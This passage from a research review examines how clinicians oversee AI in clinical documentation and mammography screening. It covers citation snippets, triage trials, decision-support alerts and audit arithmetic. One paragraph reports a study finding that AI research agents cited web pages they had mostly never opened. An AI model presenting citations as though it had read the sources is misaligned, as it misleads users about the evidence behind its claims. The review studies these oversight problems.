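*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found the same effect in a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations, even incorrect or hallucinated ones, increased trust in AI search results, and people who trusted the results more spent less time evaluating them. The study did not measure whether people ended up with the right answer.

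But accuracy can improve when the sources are useful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made participants less likely to rely on incorrect answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. Junk sources or broken links would presumably not have this effect, according to the paper.

People also report checking selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a self-report study of LLM users, 11% said they did not verify output at all, and a quarter said whether they did depended on how serious an error could be. Some checked only answers that seemed odd, which saves time but would miss errors that read naturally, such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation.

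No comparable logs for clinicians appear to have been published. Doctors may check more often than online participants because a mistake could harm a patient, or less often because they have more to read. The vendor of a click-to-inspect system could easily record how often doctors check.

A citation may not show that the model read the source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how many of the web pages cited by several AI research systems had been opened by those systems. Across four sets of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had opened 36 of the 3,060 links it cited (1.2%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had opened 395 of 1,574 (25%). The models may have relied on search result previews, which are sometimes sufficient. Verbatim snippets avoid part of this problem because software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source.

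### Why the results differ

A snippet helps if the reviewer reads it and it contains enough to reveal the error. It does harm if she takes its presence as proof. She is more likely to check the evidence when doing so takes little effort compared with the risk she sees in accepting the claim unchecked. Reading a passage already on the screen takes much less effort than searching a 20-page note.

A short calculation shows how these effects combine. Let p be the share of snippets that the reader reads carefully, and v the share of errors that a careful reading would reveal. She catches a share a of the errors when both conditions hold, and a share b otherwise:

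Catch rate with snippets = p × v × a + (1 − p × v) × b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer would catch 50% of errors without snippets. With snippets, she catches 90% when she reads one that reveals the error, but only 40% otherwise, because having a snippet reassures her even if she doesn't read it or it doesn't help.

| Display | Snippets read (p) | Errors they reveal (v) | Catch rate |
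|---|---|---|---|
| No snippets | none | none | 50% |
| Numbered citations | 10% | 60% | 43% |
| Full passage beside the claim | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Selective passage beside the claim | 80% | 10% | 44% |

On these assumptions, snippets do more good than harm only if p × v is above 0.2. The product falls short if readers check only one citation in ten, however good the sources are, or if fewer than one error in five is visible in the snippets, even when readers study every one.

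Kambhamettu and colleagues tested conditions in which readers were likely to look at the evidence and the evidence could reveal errors. The source was next to the summary, the question gave readers a reason to look, and the linked words often conflicted with the summary. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, readers could easily see the highlights, but these only showed which facts an answer had used. An answer can use every fact and still make a mistake in arithmetic or logic. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, readers rarely looked at the evidence.

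This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied both p and v while keeping everything else the same. The tasks also differed. The readers of medical notes had to answer a question about a patient, while the students judged a finished answer. People may look harder at the evidence when they have to produce an answer than when they only have to approve one. If so, links could help less at sign-off, where the doctor's task is to approve a draft.

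Snippets may also work better on flagged errors than on unflagged ones. When software flags an error, it has often found a passage that conflicts with the claim, and the reviewer can see the conflict. When it misses an error, it has labelled the claim Supported because of a passage that seemed to fit, and the same passage may mislead the reviewer. Snippets could therefore raise cf, the catch rate for flagged errors, and lower cu, the catch rate for unflagged errors. This would favour showing them in review by exception, where only cf matters. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects separately.

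### Rules for displaying snippets

These results suggest several rules for designing a review screen. Only some have been tested, and none by measuring whether clinicians catch more errors.

| Rule | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Put the passage beside the claim, or one click or hover away | Yes, mostly with patients (Kambhamettu and colleagues). Clinicians liked a similar design |
| Show the source's own words instead of a model's explanation | Yes, with online workers and general knowledge claims (Si and colleagues) |
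| Show contradicting passages with supporting ones, and date them | Not with genuine passages. Si and colleagues tested arguments written by a model |
| Mark the part of the claim that the passage does not support | No. Nguyen and colleagues marked the facts that an answer did use |
| Say when a search found nothing | Not separately |
| Do not present similar wording as proof | No |
| Show omissions by starting from the source | Partly. Xu and colleagues tested maps of news articles with university volunteers |

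The evidence is strongest for keeping the passage close to the claim, but software should still let the reader open the whole note. The third rule is the most important one to test next, because even a careful reader can't tell from a genuine but outdated passage, like the old metformin letter, that a later entry contradicts it.

Marking unsupported words could help when a quotation supports only part of a claim. For the aspirin advice whose quotation gave no starting week, the screen could highlight "twelfth week" instead of the parts that match. But the reviewer might assume that everything unmarked is correct, so the software would have to be good at finding unsupported words.

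Unless the screen shows why a snippet is missing, reviewers can't tell whether the search found nothing or the model didn't supply a citation. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to add an uncited recap, so a missing snippet there would be weak evidence about whether the recap was true.

The rule about similar wording applies to Parambath and colleagues' software, which classed a sentence as "verified" if its similarity to a source sentence reached 0.70. Similarity is useful for finding a passage, but "The patient has a history of seizures" and "The patient has no history of seizures" are very similar and mean opposite things. A doctor who clicked through to the source would see the contradiction at once, but might not click after seeing the word "verified".

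Reviewers need a different display to catch omissions. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which analyses clinicians' online discussions, describes a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary. It listed the patient's new medicines but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers, or say whether the patient was prescribed an anticonvulsant because of a seizure. Snippets from the medication record would have confirmed every drug on the list but not given the reasons for them. To help this clinician, the software would have had to find the doctors' reasoning in the notes and show that the summary left it out.

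## What happened when clinicians saw fewer cases or were called in at another point

Breast screening programmes have tried using software to decide which readers review which mammograms. Their results are easier to judge than results from clinical text because a missed cancer usually grows until someone diagnoses it, so researchers can wait and count the misses. A cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round is called an interval cancer.

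### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with software, which also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. The software, Transpara 1.7, scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

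Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If we ignore consensus meetings, this means only about one scan in eight had a second reader. The detection rates in the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

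| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are the best test of whether removing a reader did harm. There were about 82 in the software group and 93 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but it did not show that software reduces interval cancers.

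Screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have surfaced more than two years later, or never. The expert panel considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel may be right, but the follow-up is too short to confirm it.

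In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every scan, and the software's scores determined which scans also went to a second reader. This is much safer than review by exception because a person could still catch what the software scored too low. The trial is often cited as proof that software can decide which scans people need not see, but it didn't test that.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect record of missed errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). They saw none in the other 82, even in hindsight, so no reader could fairly have been expected to catch those cancers.

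Upgrading AI screening software may not help with the cancers that radiologists miss. In Norwegian data, Transpara 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 raised this to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Similarly, a hospital that tested a new text checker only on errors its clinicians had already found could see an improvement that doesn't extend to the errors they overlook.

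### A "normal" tag and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software, Vara MG, tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read a scan in the suspicious group without help. If she judged it unsuspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the region and prompted her to reconsider.

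With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way.

The safety net accounts for much of this. It displayed 2,233 warnings, and radiologists changed their minds on 1,077. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the software group. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings also marked cancers.

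The normal tag is closer to review by exception, although radiologists still read the tagged scans. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag or warning. From the 154,891 tagged scans in the software group, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. The researchers estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without software, and recalls 15% lower.

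That is the best argument in any of these studies for leaving items unread, but the 20 cancers are only those that radiologists found while quickly reading scans tagged "normal". In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had also classed as normal, a rate of 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 for the tagged scans. Readers may therefore have overlooked some cancers because of the tag, which would be automation bias. The comparison is crude because the numbers are small, radiologists chose their own viewer, and some had seen the tag in their worklist before choosing. Eisemann and colleagues also suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias, but they see a benefit in it, since radiologists become less likely to recall healthy women.

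Letting radiologists choose when to use the AI viewer caused a larger problem for the study. Some read the "normal" scans in the viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group. Their checks suggest this worked, but it protects against bias less well than randomisation does. They also had no interval cancer data yet, and some of them work at Vara, which sells the AI software.

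### Learning when to defer

MASAI and PRAIM used cut-offs on the software's score. CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, also takes into account whether the software or the clinicians are more often right on scans with a given score.

CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the software's score, the clinicians' conclusion and the true diagnosis. It then compares how accurate the software and the clinicians were across the range of scores. To take an invented example, if the software was wrong on two in 1,000 scans scoring below 0.1 and clinicians were wrong on four, CoDoC would accept the software's reading in that range. If clinicians did better between 0.1 and 0.7, it would defer to them there. On past British mammograms, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading, with no more missed cancers, and reduced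 clinicians' workload by 66%.

These decisions were simulated on old cases, so they affected no patient's care and clinicians had no chance to react to the new arrangement. The idea is still useful because CARE's calibrated thresholds limit what the software misses but don't account for whether the clinician would do better. For example, deferring to the paediatric emergency doctors on abbreviations would achieve little. But fitting a rule that accounts for this requires a large set of clinicians' independent judgements and reliable reference answers, both of which are rare for clinical text.

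### Reviewing the plan after the consultation

Software can also talk to the patient first, with a doctor brought in afterwards. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) with g-AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. g-AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat, while a second program screens each reply for individual medical advice, which g-AMIE is not allowed to give. g-AMIE then drafts a note with a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them and decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient.

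Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same rules as g-AMIE, and the reviewers did not know who had taken each history. By an automated rating, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases after review, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups of clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, so the study probably understates their ability.

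Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Judging by the published percentages, the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits to the other physicians' drafts improved the diagnoses in 12 of the 60. As in the experiments in Kyoto and Seoul, editing helped most when the draft was poor.

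The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, edited or not, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated only half of the reviewers' decisions favourably, mostly because they thought the notes needed different edits. A hospital that looked only at the acceptance rate would have thought the arrangement was working much better than these ratings suggest.

A reviewer who is called in late is also limited in what they can repair. Each scenario had ten warning symptoms that a good history should cover. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than either group of clinicians, but the transcript had no answers about the rest. The reviewing doctor had to notice which questions were missing and then contact the patient.

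### Interrupting the clinician during the visit

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the roles are reversed, and software checks the clinician's decisions. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. As they type, a tool called AI Consult reviews the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment they record. A green tick means no concern, yellow marks advice they can open or ignore, and red triggers a pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing.

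Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without a decision-support tool that ran on GPT-4o. Outside physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group each came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its staff worked on the analysis.

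An earlier version of Penda's tool ran only when the clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The final version runs whenever the clinician moves on from an important field. It checks decisions while they are still easy to change, but it interrupts clinicians more often.

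The tool's final colour helped indicate whether a visit had an error, but green did not reliably mean there was none. The table shows the share of visits with an error for each final colour.

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Estimates based on the published confidence intervals put only about a quarter of the treatment errors in visits that ended red and nearly two-thirds in visits that ended yellow. So a supervisor at Penda who reviewed only the red visits would have missed most of the remaining errors. The error rate for choosing tests was about 30% whatever the colour. The outside physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, so these rates are approximate.

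Alerts also had little effect until managers pushed clinicians to act on them. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. After Penda made the tool more reliable, added coaching and told clinicians how they compared with their peers, that share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

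*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same network that measured whether patients got better. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have had a modest benefit or none.

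Expert ratings of the notes improved in this trial too. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and raters may score fuller notes higher even if the patient received the same care. This could partly explain why the ratings improved but outcomes did not change.

Clinicians' response to the alerts could explain more of it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28.4%. In terms of the formula for escaping errors, cf was low even though the flags were mostly good.

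### What carries over to written text

The safety net's order of work seems to be the most transferable part of these studies. The radiologist sees the warning only after forming a view, so the software cannot make her less attentive during the first reading. A doctor could likewise correct a discharge summary before seeing which claims the software still flags. The Penda results also transfer fairly directly, since a clinician can dismiss a flag on a sentence as easily as a flag on a prescription.

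The reassuring figures on unread scans transfer much less well to discharge summaries. A missed cancer is eventually diagnosed, and a registry can match the date of diagnosis to the scan. If a patient returns with a bleed, somebody may trace it to a wrong drug dose in the summary, but most false sentences never lead to an event that anyone connects with them. A hospital could therefore run review by exception for years without learning its rate of missed errors.

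Mammography software also has a single task, detecting cancer, and a missed cancer always matters. A summary, however, can contain many kinds of error, and a threshold that works for invented procedures may fail for errors in abbreviations.

Finally, a missed error in a record can spread. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used a model to add an unsupported possible diagnosis to each of 300 hospital patients' records, in cautious wording a doctor might use. They then asked Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model from 2026, to summarise each stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. The summaries nearly always still called it "possible", but the usual quality scores did not reflect the change.

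Because of such copying, an unread error in text does more harm than the formula estimates, since the formula counts it only once. The copying also makes early checks more valuable than late ones.

### Measuring what nobody reviewed

Since the truth about unflagged text will not arrive by itself, a hospital has to go and look for it.

**Random audits.** The simplest method is to draw unflagged statements at random and have clinicians check them against the record. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. (A handy approximation is three divided by the sample size.)

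This assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the upper limit on the true error rate rises from 1% to about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6). That is above the 1.47% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found without any software check, so finding no errors in 300 statements would not show that the software had removed any.

A check with a recall of 0.88 would cut that 1.47% to about 0.18%. To bring the upper limit down to 0.2%, the same auditors would have to check about 2,500 statements and find no errors, which would take roughly 100 hours at the pace of VeriFact's labellers. If the true rate were 0.18%, they would probably find two or three errors, so the hospital should expect a range instead of a clean result. It should also take the statements from many documents, because errors cluster in the difficult ones.

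Before Penda expanded AI Consult, its quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to judge. With a sample that small, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have been as high as about 3%, so the audit didn't show that such advice was very rare. In the later trial, experts rated 4.2% of the red-alert outputs as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different versions of the tool and different kinds of output.

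Auditing for omissions takes longer, because auditors have to start from the patient's record.

A hospital can check whether auditors catch 60% of errors by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the auditors correct. It can use the same errors to test the software and the clinicians who sign the notes. With 50 planted errors, an estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

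An error planted to test clinicians could reach a patient's record. Using copies of old documents avoids this risk, but the clinician doesn't know the patient and may guess that it is a test. Planting errors in live drafts is more realistic but requires a reliable way to remove them before anyone can act on the note. Clinicians may also resent being tested without notice, so a hospital should at least tell them that such tests happen.

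Planted errors are hard to write well. When a clinician reviewed 24 of the diagnoses that Liu and colleagues had added, only 14 were genuine errors. On a test that counted all 24 as errors, a reviewer who made no mistakes would have corrected only those 14 and scored 58%. Planted errors also tend to be more obvious than natural ones, which makes reviewers and software look better than they are. A hospital could reduce this problem by reusing real errors from past audits, including wrongly expanded abbreviations.

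A third check is to record what clinicians think before they see the software's output. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the software's result. Scans above a set risk score then went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. Because the readings were independent, researchers could see what each reader would have missed alone.

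Abaluck, Pless and colleagues used a similar order at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Health workers drafted a care plan, then saw an LLM's feedback and could revise the plan. Physicians on site examined the same patients and compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided another check for common conditions. Examining the patients is a far better standard than rating notes, but it requires a second examination for every patient.

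Grolleau and colleagues plan a pilot that includes a list of key facts. For a discharge summary, this list could serve the same purpose if the doctor writes it before opening the draft. Writing the list takes perhaps a minute, whereas writing a whole summary first would use up the time the draft was meant to save. A hospital could therefore ask doctors for full independent summaries for a small random sample of patients, and for short lists more often.

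### Choosing where the clinician comes in

The ratings below describe the evidence that each arrangement catches errors or keeps patients safe. Evidence from scans is a weaker guide to text.

| Where the clinician comes in | Condition that favours it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names key facts before reading the draft | Omissions are the main worry, and the doctor knows the patient | Very weak: a pilot is planned, with no results on errors caught |
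| Reads every draft at sign-off | Errors are ones a treating doctor would recognise, and she has time to look | Weak to moderate: small studies, with catch rates from about 27% to 83% |
| Reads everything, then sees a warning about what she passed | Warnings are few, and she will reconsider seriously | Moderate for scans (PRAIM, large but not randomised); untested for text |
| Reads everything once, and a second reader sees only high-risk items | Two people already read each item | Strong for scans (MASAI, randomised); untested for text |
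| Sees only flagged items | Recall is high and measured locally, and audits continue | Weak for scans (estimates from PRAIM and CoDoC); very weak for text |
| Gets an alert while deciding | The decision is still easy to change, and managers follow up ignored alerts | Moderate for better notes (Penda); no proven benefit to patients |
| Reviews a plan after software has questioned the patient | Waiting is safe, and the doctor can go back to the patient | Weak: one study with actors |
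| Audits a random sample later | Unread text would otherwise go unmeasured | The arithmetic is sound, but it corrects few errors itself |
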